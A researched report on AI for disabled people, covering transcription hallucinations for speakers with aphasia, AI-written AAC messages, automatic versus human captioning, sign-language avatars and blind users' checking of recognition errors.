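Koenecke, Choi and colleagues' *Careless Whisper* (2024) first drew wide attention to invented text in transcripts. The researchers split interviews with people who had aphasia and a control group without it into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, then ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. Inventions tended to change between runs, so the researchers checked by hand the segments where the two transcripts differed and contained extra words.

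The researchers found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that came out identically both times. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Among speakers matched for age, education and other characteristics, the rates were slightly further apart, at 1.8% and 1.1%.

The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. When one speaker described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". When another talked about a doctor's appointment, it added remarks about a handicap. Other transcripts ended with thanks to viewers for watching, probably because Whisper was trained on online videos.

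Pauses seem to be an important cause of invented text, since the decoder may keep producing words when the speaker stops. Recordings from speakers with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% in the control group. Recordings with a higher share of silence were more likely to contain invented text, even after the researchers accounted for aphasia and the number of words.

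If each sentence independently carried a 1.7% risk of invented text, someone who put 100 sentences a day through the 2023 version would encounter it on about four days in five.

OpenAI soon improved the service. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, it invented text in only 12. Chance alone doesn't explain the drop, since it had invented text in 125 of the segments in both earlier runs. Nine of the remaining 12 came from speakers with aphasia. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified version of Whisper, later produced no harmful inventions on the same recordings, though it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

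Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through five other companies' services, found no comparable invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That was a weak test because they had picked the segments on which Whisper failed, and another recogniser might have failed on different ones.

Later evidence suggests that the problem is wider. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check seven recognisers' transcripts of 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls. All seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia and the modified Whisper, invented text. The share of transcripts containing inventions ranged from 21% to 44% across the recognisers, but users should expect far lower rates, because the researchers deliberately chose clips that the recognisers transcribed differently. A language model rated more than a quarter of each recogniser's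 inventions as severely distorting the meaning.

Barański and colleagues found that a speech recogniser can insert words nobody said even when it gets nearly everything else right, in one case with a word error rate of only 6.25%. Many of the insertions were short, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yeah". These may be harmless in an earnings call, but if a nurse has just asked a patient with dysarthria to agree to a procedure, an invented "okay" could be mistaken for consent. The speakers in the study weren't chosen for impaired speech, so it can't update the figures for aphasia.

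### Garbled or fluent

As with the old print readers, a garbled mistake is usually safer than a plausible one. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which a reader can easily recognise as "orchestra violins". A reader has no such clue when the mistake is a complete sentence about something the speaker never mentioned, and may think differently of the speaker afterwards. A person who already has trouble being understood may also find that mistake harder to correct.

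A more accurate recogniser can still be the better choice when its mistakes are harder to notice, depending on what is at stake. Suppose one recogniser gets 20% of sentences wrong, but listeners notice 95% of the mistakes. Another gets only 5% wrong, but listeners notice just half of the mistakes. In every 100 sentences, the speaker has to repeat 19 with the first recogniser, and one mistake goes unnoticed. With the second, the speaker repeats only two or three, but two or three mistakes go unnoticed. Most people would probably choose the second for a chat with a shopkeeper, but the first would be better for telling a paramedic about a drug allergy, because fewer mistakes go unnoticed.

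Developers can influence which kinds of mistakes a recogniser makes. Nadrchal and colleagues' system discards a transcript if the model's average confidence in it is too low, so the user gets nothing and knows to try again. It also favours words from a Czech dictionary and the training sessions. Favouring these words greatly reduced errors, but it may also make the remaining errors look more like real speech.

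The speaker is the best safeguard when they are present. Condado hears what AVoz says and repeats himself if it is wrong. But the other person hears the mistake at the same time, so Condado can only correct it afterward. An app could show him the text first and wait for his approval, but this would make the pause in every exchange longer. It would also work less well for people with aphasia who have difficulty reading.

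Speakers lose that safeguard when someone else runs the recogniser. A doctor's note-taking software or a company's system for screening video interviews may transcribe a person with aphasia who never sees the transcript. If the software invents a symptom, the doctor may treat it as something the patient reported, whereas a garbled line would give the doctor a reason to ask.

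## How much should AI write for people who cannot speak?

Most people speak at more than 150 words a minute. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) notes that some users of text-based AAC produce about 2, so a ten-word reply takes them five minutes. *Why So Serious?* (Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical range of 12 to 18 words a minute, about a tenth of the speed of speech.

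AI can narrow this gap by writing part of what the user says, but the more it writes, the more likely the sentence is to differ from the one they would have written. AAC users who can read will often notice the difference, but fixing a sentence can take them another half a minute, so they may leave it uncorrected.

### Why every action counts

Someone who can't use their hands may type by looking at letters on a screen while a camera tracks their eyes. But they also need their eyes to see the screen, so any glance could trigger an unintended click. *iPhoneme* (2026) calls this the Midas touch problem. The usual remedy is to make the user hold their gaze on each key for a set time, which prevents some accidental selections but slows every deliberate one. In a pointing test with 69 people, *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026) found an error rate of 19.1% by eye and 1.8% by hand.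 Experienced gaze typists probably do better, but undoing each error takes at least one more selection.

Other people use a switch, which they might operate with a finger, a cheek or a puff of air. The software typically highlights letters or groups of letters in turn, and the user activates the switch when the software reaches the right one. In Nomon, a single-switch system that Frisch and colleagues discuss, choosing one letter can take several activations.

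The low-tech alternative is a letter board. An assistant holds it up and works out which letters the user is looking at. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* notes that eye trackers are fairly expensive and need calibrating, but let people communicate without an assistant. But *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people with late-stage ALS can't use eye trackers, because their eyes tire or move poorly or they can't keep their head still.

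### Seven letters for a seven-word sentence

Word prediction leaves the user most in control, because the user approves each sentence one word at a time. After "I'd like a cup of", the keyboard might offer "tea", and the user can take it or keep typing. Older predictors use only the last few words, while a large language model can use the whole conversation.

Abbreviation expansion saves more work. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes SpeakFaster, a Google system in which the user types the first letter of each word. A language model uses those letters and the conversation so far to suggest five sentences.

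Suppose the user wants to say "I saw him play in the bedroom", an example from the study. Typing it in full takes 23 letters, 6 spaces and one more action to make the device speak. With SpeakFaster, the user types "ishpitb" and, if the right sentence appears, selects it with one more action. But "I saw him play in the backyard" has the same initials. If that is the closest option shown, the user can select it, then select "backyard", pick "bedroom" from a list of replacements and have the device speak the result. If nothing is close, the user can start spelling "bedroom".

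The times below assume 4 seconds per action, 13 seconds to read and choose a sentence, and 7 seconds to choose a replacement word. These are close to the averages for one man with ALS in the study.

| What the user does | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Types the whole sentence | 30 | 120 s |
| Finds the right sentence in the first list | 8 | 41 s |
| Replaces "backyard" with "bedroom" | 11 | 56 s |
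| Spells "bedr", then finds the sentence | 14 | 74 s |
| Speaks the "backyard" sentence by mistake, then types "no, bedroom" | 20 | 89 s |

A fairer comparison is with a keyboard that predicts words. In Cai and colleagues' simulation, Google's phone keyboard saved 48% of actions, which would reduce the 30 actions to about 16. SpeakFaster needs far fewer than that when its first list contains the right sentence, but only slightly fewer when the user has to spell. It needs more when the user speaks the wrong sentence, which also leaves the listener with the wrong idea for most of a minute.

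### What SpeakFaster achieved

The simulation assumed a user who makes no mistakes. The better of two versions of SpeakFaster saved 66% of actions, and about two-thirds of sentences appeared in the first list of suggestions. That share roughly halved when the model had no access to the earlier conversation. To provide that access in daily life, a device would have to listen to everyone the user talks to, and those people may not want it to.

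Cai and colleagues then tried the system with 19 people who could type by hand. The participants were 13% faster on average with scripted sentences but 10% slower when they composed their own, because reading the suggestions took up the time they saved on typing.

For someone who types by eye, reading takes less time than typing. With his usual gaze keyboard, which also predicted words, the man with ALS took about 14.8 seconds per word on scripted sentences. With SpeakFaster he took about 9.2 seconds, including 5.2 seconds on the system's extra steps, such as reading and choosing. His speed rose from 4.1 to 6.5 words a minute. When he composed his own sentences it rose from 4.4 to 6.4, but there were too few sentences to rule out chance. Corrections also worked less well in his own sentences. He found an acceptable word in the list of replacements only 21% of the time, compared with 58% for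 scripted sentences.

A second man with ALS averaged 10.4 words a minute with SpeakFaster, compared with 8.1 during six months of everyday typing. The higher figure comes from 27 phrases in test conversations with a researcher, which may have been easier than his everyday ones. Two people are also too few to show how much others would gain. Still, going from 4 words a minute to 6 is a considerable improvement for someone with no faster way to talk, though 6 is still far too slow for a lively dinner conversation.

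### Keywords and whole replies

Some systems need even less input. The user enters a few keywords, and the AI fills in the rest of the message. In *GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content*, Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025) gave language models three keywords and an emotion. For "finals", "semester", "math" and "anxious", one result was "I feel so nervous about my math finals this semester." When the same emotion was given as an emoji, the result was "I'm so happy I passed my math finals this semester!" Both sentences use all three keywords. Newer models may interpret the emoji better, but the keywords still don't show whether the user has taken the exam.

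Systems that draw on context can propose a reply before the user has typed anything. *SocializeChat* (2025) bases its suggestions on a user's recorded memories. Sixteen Mandarin speakers, mostly in their sixties, tried it and averaged about one exchange a minute. Seven said the suggestions perfectly matched what they wanted to say, four said they mostly matched, three said they moderately matched, and two reported a mismatch. Participants chose without much hesitation, which *SocializeChat* takes as a sign that the suggestions were good. That may be right, but people also choose quickly when they settle for a sentence that is only close to what they meant.

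People with aphasia could benefit a great deal from this sort of help, since they may know what they mean but be unable to find the words. They also have more difficulty checking the result. *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that turns a person's broken speech into several complete sentences, from which the person picks one. The four people with aphasia who rated it found it easy to use, though they tried it only on prepared questions about booking a holiday. Clinicians were more cautious about its benefits. The paper also reports tests of small models that could respond faster, in which those with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters hallucinated heavily.

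A fluent sentence isn't necessarily what the person wants. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) describes a system instructed to write simple sentences of at most ten words, which participants with aphasia often still found too complex. One woman said a bus driver will think you're drunk without a ready-made opening such as "Hi, I had a stroke. Can you help me?", which needs hardly any AI.

### When timing matters more than wording

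Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, lost his speech at 15 and talks by typing on his phone. He types fast, but his jokes often come too late. For *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg and colleagues built four interfaces that help write jokes during a conversation and tried them with five AAC users.

The simplest interface, Full-auto, proposed a joke based on the last five sentences. The user could ask for another but couldn't steer it. Some participants still preferred it to interfaces that gave them more control, and one called it the best so far "due to simplicity". This surprised the researchers, because AAC users in earlier work had been reluctant to leave such decisions to AI.

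Another interface let people pick the remark they wanted to joke about, and it matched what they meant better than the other interfaces did. But two participants, one using a joystick and the other eye gaze, had so much trouble scrolling back through the conversation that they never used this feature. An interface can offer choices that only people with good motor control can make, and those who most need to save effort may be left with the fully automatic version.

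The conversations were role-plays about things like ordering pizza, so a bad joke did little harm. People might well want more control in an argument with their landlord.

### A model trained on one man's conversations

Weinberg later tested a much more personal system on himself, described in *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026). He logged his side of face-to-face conversations for seven months, a total of 19,764 messages. The team removed some, including 269 that a filter flagged as toxic, and trained a version of GPT-4.1-mini on the rest for about $120. For the next three months, his phone suggested how to finish his sentences as he typed.

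He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. In those messages he accepted an average of 7.5 words, and in 114 of them he accepted every word offered. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with accepted suggestions and 31.4 without them. But the speeds varied widely, and he may have accepted suggestions mostly in messages that were easy to predict, so the system may account for little of the difference.

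The model was best at things he had often said. It helped him explain his research, switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he does, and described a knish as "basically a pastry filled with stuff like potatoes". While helping a friend fix code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. In two hours at an airport, when he was in a hurry, he rejected all 130.

Training the model changed how he talked. He swore less and made fewer dark jokes because he knew the app was saving his words, and he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. He then chose not to train the model on profanity or dark humour, because he didn't trust it to use them only when appropriate. As a result, the model's suggestions were more polite than he was. They could also reveal too much, such as details of his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at work.

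These results are hard to apply to slower typists. Weinberg can reject a suggestion by continuing to type, at about 30 words a minute. Someone producing 2 words a minute could need several minutes to write an alternative, so they might accept far more suggestions, including ones that don't sound like them.

### The sound of the voice

AI also produces the voice that speaks the words. Companies can clone a person's voice from recordings, which helps people with ALS who record themselves before they lose their speech, but not people who have never been able to speak clearly. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries. Most considered their current voice adequate for practical purposes, but a majority rated it poorly for ease of personalisation. Nonbinary and transgender respondents and those born outside the United States gave lower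 ratings for how well their voice matched their identity.

Of the 27 AAC users in Hanuschock and Silverman's AFB survey, 14 (52%) said their voice represented them somewhat or very well, 26% said it was OK, and six (22%) said it didn't represent them at all. Even in a random sample this small, the true figure for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than two-thirds. Being understood was less of a problem; 82% said people always or mostly understood their voice.

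Those answers concern the sound of the voice and don't show how much people want AI to write, but the suggestions for improvement give a hint. One person wanted a system that could "better predict what I want to say based on context". Another wanted AI to be an "intellectual advocate" that would translate their complex ideas into accessible language, which a system that only finished words couldn't do.

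Users may have little control over a synthetic voice even after finding one they like. Weinberg used voices that sounded nothing like him for more than ten years before he designed one with an Argentine accent using ElevenLabs, a voice company. When ElevenLabs updated its model, his voice changed, sometimes switching accents mid-sentence.

### Whose words are they?

van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine someone hearing a slightly wrong sentence from a device and thinking, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" They are writing about brain implants that decode attempted speech, but they note that existing AAC systems with predictive text raise some of the same issues. Weinberg did something similar when the model finished a sentence about a study with "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't initially intended to say that, but it was true and useful, so he kept it.

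This isn't necessarily a problem. People who can speak often start a sentence without knowing exactly how it will end, and they also pick up phrases from others. But saying something else takes more effort with AAC. Someone who has been typing with their eyes all afternoon may accept a bland reply because they are tired, and the listener will think it is what they wanted to say.

Frisch and colleagues suggest that a system could detect fatigue and offer longer predictions as the user tires. This would save effort when users most need it, but the AI would also write more of the text when they are less able to correct it. Letting users turn on longer predictions themselves would reduce that risk, since they would at least know that the suggestions had changed.

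People often read Weinberg's screen as he typed, and sometimes mistook AI suggestions for his words before he had accepted them. Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and credit the AI with the user's own words. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me," though the AI had contributed to only about one message in 43. This second mistake could be especially damaging for people whom others already underestimate. In earlier research cited by *Why So Serious?*, AAC users worried that AI-written replies would make them seem incapable of communicating or unwilling to make the effort.

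### Consent and testimony

An approximate sentence isn't good enough when a person is agreeing to surgery or accusing someone of assault. SpeakFaster's rules shorten a contraction to its first letter, so "I do want surgery" and "I don't want surgery" both become "idws". The user would see the full sentence before choosing it, but the two options look very similar, and selecting by gaze is error-prone.

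Courts have already had to decide whether stored phrases count as a witness's own words. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* (Chandler, Van der Loos and colleagues, 2022) discusses *Byndom v. State*, in which a woman with cerebral palsy and an intellectual disability used a speech device to testify about a sexual assault. A rehabilitation worker had asked her yes-or-no questions to find out what she wanted programmed into the device for court. The trial judge excluded the programmed statements as hearsay but allowed her yes-or-no answers, and the jury convicted. In 2001 the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld the conviction, reasoning that the device's words weren't hearsay when she was present and could use it to answer questions directly.

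A generated sentence is harder to defend than a stored one because nobody can predict what the model will propose. Chandler and colleagues worry that predictive AI could bring a device closer to facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm as they point to letters. Critics fear that the helper influences the message, and the technique has led to unreliable accusations of abuse. The comparison is a useful warning, but a SpeakFaster user types the letters and picks the sentence without a helper touching them, and a log could show what they typed and which sentences they rejected.

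### What silence costs

Without AI help, people may still not get to speak for themselves, because a companion may finish their sentence or the conversation may move on before they reply. Listeners may also take slow replies as a sign of incompetence. Typing remarks in advance avoids the delay, but Cai and colleagues point out that it sacrifices spontaneity.

Being unable to speak up can also be dangerous. Chandler and colleagues cite a survey of 40 AAC users in which 45% had experienced crime or abuse, most often by someone they knew. Most of them also had physical disabilities, which may account for some of the risk, but difficulty communicating makes abuse harder to report.

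Legal tests of whether a patient can make their own medical decisions usually include the ability to communicate a choice. Chandler and colleagues quote an argument that yes-or-no answers are not enough for a decision such as ending life support, because the patient has to be able to explain and discuss it. AI-assisted sentences can convey far more than eye blinks, but they leave some doubt about who wrote them, whereas a doctor can easily verify a blink.

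A patient could discuss the treatment with as much prediction as they like, then spell out the decision with prediction turned off and confirm it by answering yes-or-no questions, some worded so that "no" confirms the decision. Chandler and colleagues propose a similar check for brain implants, in which the user approves or rejects each sentence with a separate signal. Spelling out and confirming everything this way would be far too slow for ordinary conversation, but a decision about surgery is worth a few extra minutes.

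For everything else, users can decide how much to delegate, as long as the device makes it easy to switch. The same person might want the AI to write a whole joke in a bar, finish a familiar explanation at work and leave every word of an apology to them. They would have little choice if changing the setting took ten gaze selections. Weinberg's app had a button at the top that turned suggestions off, and he used it on a camping trip when the poor signal made them too slow.

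## Can automatic captions replace human captioners?

Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers now rate automatic captions about as highly as the captions on American live television, most of which are probably produced by people. Automatic captions are also the obvious choice for conversations where nobody would hire a captioner. Skilled human captioners still make fewer mistakes, which matters most at a medical appointment or in court, where one wrong word can do serious harm.

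### How live captioning works

People can speak up to ten times as fast as they can type, according to *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025). Live captioners therefore don't use an ordinary keyboard. A stenographer presses several keys at once to record a syllable or a whole word, and software turns these combinations into text. Other captioners "respeak", repeating everything they hear in a clear, steady voice to a speech recogniser, so some human captions already depend on speech recognition. In the United States, live captioning for a class, meeting or appointment is called CART (Communication Access Realtime Translation).

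Automatic captioning sends the original speech straight to speech-recognition software, without a captioner. The software can either show each word immediately and correct it later, which makes the text jump about, or wait until it has heard more of the sentence. One deaf or hard-of-hearing respondent to the AFB survey said they would accept slower captions if the quality improved.

| | Human captioner | Automatic captions |
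|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, and payable for every session | Low, and often included in a phone or meeting app |
| Notice | Usually needs booking, even to work remotely | None |
| Delay | Typically 7 to 12 seconds on US live television, including transmission | About 2 seconds with punctuation |
| Speaker labels | Usually included | Often missing |
| Specialist terms | Can prepare, but may struggle with unfamiliar jargon | Often wrong, though some apps accept a list of terms |
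| Other sounds | Can describe laughter or an alarm | Often missing or wrong |

Developers of newer apps are trying to close some of these gaps. *Captio AI* (Dovžan Kukić, 2026), a product announcement, describes a phone app that labels each line with the speaker's name once it has about 20 seconds of that person's speech. Users can enter names and medical terms in advance, and the app underlines words it may have got wrong. Human captioners have weaknesses too. *CARTGPT* (2025), a study that consulted ten professionals, lists background noise, technical jargon and rapid speech among the conditions that make their captions worse.

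### Which captions do readers prefer?

Caption users in the AFB survey preferred human captions to AI ones by 64% to 14%, and the other 22% said the two were equally good. Hanuschock and Silverman found a stronger preference for human captions among disabled users (67%) than among nondisabled ones (60%). But only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing, so the 67% mostly reflects the views of hearing people with other disabilities. Respondents also gave a general opinion, which they may have formed when automatic captions were much worse.

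People who rated actual captions gave a different answer. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (Thompson, Waller and colleagues, 2026), 216 regular caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, watched clips from a set of 70 that the researchers had recorded from live American television. Some clips had the original broadcast captions, and others had automatic captions from AppTek, a company that supplies broadcasters. The researchers showed each kind both in sync with the sound and with a realistic delay. Participants rated caption quality and how much they had understood out of 7.

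| Captions | Average delay | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Automatic | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Broadcast | 8.5 seconds | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic | 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |

Automatic and human captions did almost equally well when neither was delayed, but with realistic delays the automatic captions did much better because they arrived sooner. One participant found captions with mistakes easier to follow than delayed ones, "unless a large chunk was missing entirely". Hard-of-hearing viewers were especially critical of late captions, probably because many of them listen while they read, and late captions don't match what they hear.

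This is good evidence that automatic captions can match what American viewers currently get, but weaker evidence that they can match a good captioner. Broadcasters don't disclose how they produce their captions, so some of the "human" ones may have been automatic. The broadcast captions were also fairly poor. In earlier American studies, human captions averaged above 98 on NER, a quality score out of 100, but only 11 of these 70 clips reached 98 with their broadcast captions, and only four did with automatic ones. Participants also rated their own understanding rather than taking a quiz.

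*CARTGPT* gives a result more favourable to human captioners. Its designers used a language model to correct professional captioners' text by comparing it with an automatic transcript. On 39.7 hours of medical, technical and conversational speech, the corrected captions improved word accuracy by 5.6% over the captioners alone and by 17.3% over a leading speech recogniser, which puts the captioners roughly 11 or 12% ahead of the recogniser. Sixteen deaf and hard-of-hearing people also found the corrected captions easier to understand, particularly for technical speech, so the best captions may come from using both.

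People can also correct automatic captions. Kuhn and colleagues had groups of three untrained hearing people fix them while a ten-minute German science video played. The groups reduced the word error rate from 9.3% to an average of 6.2%. Separately, 25 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched the video and rated captions with error rates of about 2% or 5% as much easier to understand than those with 10% or 15%, so a few percentage points can matter a lot. The video had a professional narrator with clear pronunciation, though, and captions for a noisy meeting would be harder to correct.

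These participants also preferred having a person involved for its own sake. One called human captioners' mistakes "forgivable", while others found automatic captions irritating. A human captioner in the room can ask a speaker to repeat something or write that a word was inaudible.

### One lost word

Word error rate does not measure how much an error changes the meaning. Suppose a doctor says, "You should not take the blue tablets on the morning of your operation, which is on the fourteenth of May." One missing or wrong word in this 20-word sentence gives an error rate of 5%. If the caption drops "not", the patient may take the tablets. If it changes "fourteenth" to "fourth", the patient turns up ten days early. A caption that ends "on fourteenth May" has lost two words and scores 10%, although the message is intact. In a real case, one AFB respondent's captions gave the wrong date for their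 citizenship ceremony.

Over an appointment with 1,500 words, or about ten minutes of speech, the lost "not" adds less than 0.07 percentage points to the error rate.

Some newer measures try to take meaning into account. NER, which regulators in Britain and Canada have adopted, relies on trained people to judge how serious each error is:

$$\text{NER}=100\times\frac{N-E-R}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of words in the captions. $E$ is the weighted total of editing errors, where the captions leave out or change what the speaker meant, and $R$ is the weighted total of recognition errors, such as "flour" for "flower". In the original version, a minor error adds 0.25 and the most serious kind adds 1. The doctor's sentence without its "not" scores 95, which is below the usual pass mark of 98. But if the captions for the rest of the 1,500-word appointment are perfect, the whole appointment scores 99.9.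 Weighting errors by seriousness doesn't help much if the score averages them over a long conversation.

ACE2, an automated measure, uses a language model to estimate how important each word is and how much a substitution changes the meaning. Thompson and colleagues averaged its scores over all the sentences in a clip, so one disastrous sentence could again have little effect on the clip's score.

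They also compared all three measures with viewers' ratings. For broadcast captions, word error rate had a correlation of −0.69 with perceived quality, so it accounted for about 47% of the variation between clips. For automatic captions the correlation was −0.39, or about 15% of the variation, and neither NER nor ACE2 did better. The automatic captions varied less in accuracy, which may partly explain the weaker correlations.

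Word error rate also made the automatic captions look twice as good as the broadcast ones (17% against 34%), although viewers rated the two about equally when both were in sync. Human captioners sometimes shorten what they hear, and word error rate counts every missing word as an error even if the reader loses nothing important. A broadcaster that compares the two by word error rate alone will therefore tend to overestimate the automatic captions.

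### Talk that nobody books a captioner for

Trained captioners are scarce as well as expensive. A deaf contributor to The JCR, a magazine for court reporters and captioners, considers human captioning essential in healthcare but uses automatic transcription every day. When they can't follow someone, they turn on the microphone in a notes app. The app sometimes writes "88" for "ADA" (the Americans with Disabilities Act), but the realistic alternative is to ask the speaker to repeat everything or to give up.

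Automatic captions also clearly help with recorded video, much of which would otherwise have no captions. Among the deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the AFB survey who used AI captions, 85% used them on recorded videos and 70% in video meetings. For a weekly meeting of four colleagues, automatic captions may be the only kind available every week.

Conversations in small groups are still difficult to follow with captions. People interrupt each other, and without speaker labels a reader may not know whether the manager or the trainee just agreed to something. A television viewer can often see who is talking, but someone reading captions on a phone at a dinner table has to look up to find out and may miss the next line.

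Captions can also fail on what disabled people themselves say. One AFB respondent called them "horrible" at transcribing some AAC devices, and they can mistranscribe deaf people's speech too. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) adapts the recogniser to each speaker during the conversation, which can reduce its error rate.

Automatic captions also take effort from the reader. Of the deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used them daily, 47% had to request them or set them up at least half the time, compared with 22% of less frequent users.

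### Clinics, courts and classrooms

*Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) tested automatic captions in mock appointments with ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults who preferred to speak English. Medical students in surgical masks played the doctors, and two tablets showed doctor and patient the same captions. When checked against professional captioners' transcripts, the captions had a word error rate between 13% and 17% for each participant's full session. The system often got medical terms wrong because it had not been adapted to them.

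Participants nevertheless said they trusted the captions in 26 of 29 scenarios. They could hear some of the speech, so they may have corrected many of the errors themselves. But the conversations covered ordinary complaints such as back pain, and one participant wondered how the system would handle more complex terminology.

Even so, automatic captions would help many patients. Deaf people who sign often get an interpreter at US clinics, but those who speak are less likely to be offered captions, and they can't lip-read a clinician who is wearing a mask. The study also cites earlier evidence that live captions helped patients remember a conversation about consenting to anaesthesia. A sensible arrangement might be to use automatic captions for most of an appointment and have the doctor write down drug names, doses and dates. If the patient is deciding whether to have surgery, a human captioner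 is worth the wait unless the surgery is urgent.

In court, a misheard answer can affect the verdict, and a deaf defendant may have no later chance to object. Human captions may also cost little extra there, since a stenographer may already be recording the hearing and can send the same text to the defendant's screen.

Classes are a harder case because they run for hours every week and are full of specialist terms. Classmates could correct the captions cheaply, but they might learn less themselves. In a quiz about a video, Kuhn and colleagues found that people who had corrected its captions answered an average of 4 questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who had only watched it. A school would therefore need someone whose only job was to correct the captions.

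Deaf organisations generally object to automatic captions replacing people by default, not to every use of them. The World Federation of the Deaf and IFHOH, its counterpart for hard-of-hearing people, warned against "uncritical and hasty" use of speech recognition in telephone relay services, where an operator connects deaf and hearing callers. In the United States, the National Association of the Deaf has asked for an official ruling on caption quality. The proposed CART Act would go further by requiring human captions for official federal communications. Brehm (2026), in *From the ADA to the CART Act*, supports the proposal on behalf of the National Court Reporters Association, whose members would benefit from the work.

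### Can AI interpret sign language?

Captions don't give every deaf person full access, because many deaf people's first language is a sign language and the written language is their second. The National Association of the Deaf objects on similar grounds to relying on captions alone for emergency briefings. Sign language interpreters are scarce, with about 850 in Germany for some 80,000 people, according to Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability*.

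An AI signing system has to translate the words and then animate a figure, or avatar, that signs the translation. Facial expressions, gaze and lip movements carry part of the meaning, so the avatar has to reproduce them as well as the hand movements.

Wasserroth and colleagues tested whether a small group of expert signers could understand an avatar's train announcements in German Sign Language. The signers saw the avatar through a headset and repeated what they understood. Comprehension stayed low, even when they could move and resize the figure. The avatar lacked lip movements and facial expressions, and its hand shapes were indistinct. The announcements were pre-recorded, so errors in live translation can't explain the result.

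Newer systems may well be clearer, but researchers often test them in ways that make understanding easier. For *SeRV* (2026), five professional signers read the English text before choosing which of three avatars conveyed it best. For *SignGPT* (2026), 12 Deaf signers saw a translation of each question before rating the signed answers, and were told to ignore animation flaws as far as possible. A passenger at a station doesn't have the text, and can't ignore a badly animated hand that is signing the platform number.

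Signapse already sells an *AI Sign Language Translator* that provides live British and American Sign Language for video streams, signage and events. Google has released a free tool that turns American Sign Language into text for messages and web searches, but it is intended only for low-stakes communication (Glenn, 2026, *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*). Signing a message is also safer than relying on a signing avatar, because a signer who reads English can check the text before sending it.

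WFD and the sign language interpreters' association WASLI (2018) were already concerned about how public authorities were deciding when to use avatars. In its introduction to the European Union of the Deaf's *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Spanish sign language centre CNLSE warns that companies present avatars as cheaper alternatives to professional interpreters. *ASL and AI tools*, a position statement from Gallaudet University's linguistics department, asks developers to involve deaf people throughout and to train their systems on signing by deaf people who sign every day. Much of the signing online is poor training data because it comes from learners' homework and from interpreters.

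These objections are strongest when a person could do the job in advance. A medicine leaflet, for example, is the same for every patient, so a deaf signer could record it once and other signers could check it before anyone relied on it. Yet 3BL Media's *When Words Stay Silent*, a promotional article about the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, presents avatars as a way to make these leaflets accessible.

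## Do users notice errors, and what harm follows?

In one experiment, blind people caught about half of the mistakes their apps made and felt sure of most of the wrong answers they accepted. In the AFB survey, 21% of blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions said a mistake had hurt them at some point, compared with 9% of sighted users.

The danger of a mistake depends heavily on whether the user catches it in time. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they check AI answers. One participant, who worked at a school, had asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their office phone so that their family could call in an emergency. Before passing the number on, the participant dialled it and reached the school counsellor instead. If they hadn't checked, their family might have discovered the mistake during an emergency.

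Catching a mistake doesn't always supply the right answer, though. The phone call didn't tell the employee their own extension.

### Half of the mistakes

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) gave 12 blind and low-vision people a phone app and 15 products, including drinks cans, crisps and dried herbs. At home, participants photographed one product at a time, heard the app name it and judged whether the name was right. They went through the full set twice. The app, which wasn't generative, chose one of 15 names or said "Don't know", in which case the participant took another photo.

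| App's answer | Participant's verdict | Average number per person | Share of verdicts given with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 21.8 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.2 | 76% |
| Wrong | Right | 3.7 | 84% |

On average, participants caught 49% of the mistakes they encountered, though some did far better than others. The answers they accepted with certainty were hardly more likely to be correct than the rest. According to the figures in the table, about 14% of all the answers they accepted were wrong, as were about 14% of those they accepted with certainty.

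Practice didn't help either. Participants caught 51% of mistakes the first time through and 46% the second, a difference that could be chance, although they decided faster the second time. Yet eight of the 12 disagreed that mistakes were hard to identify, perhaps because they were thinking of the obvious ones. One participant could tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes because broth is more liquid, but cans of Coca-Cola and Diet Coke feel the same. Another realised that the app had confused two flavours of sparkling water only when it called both cans apricot.

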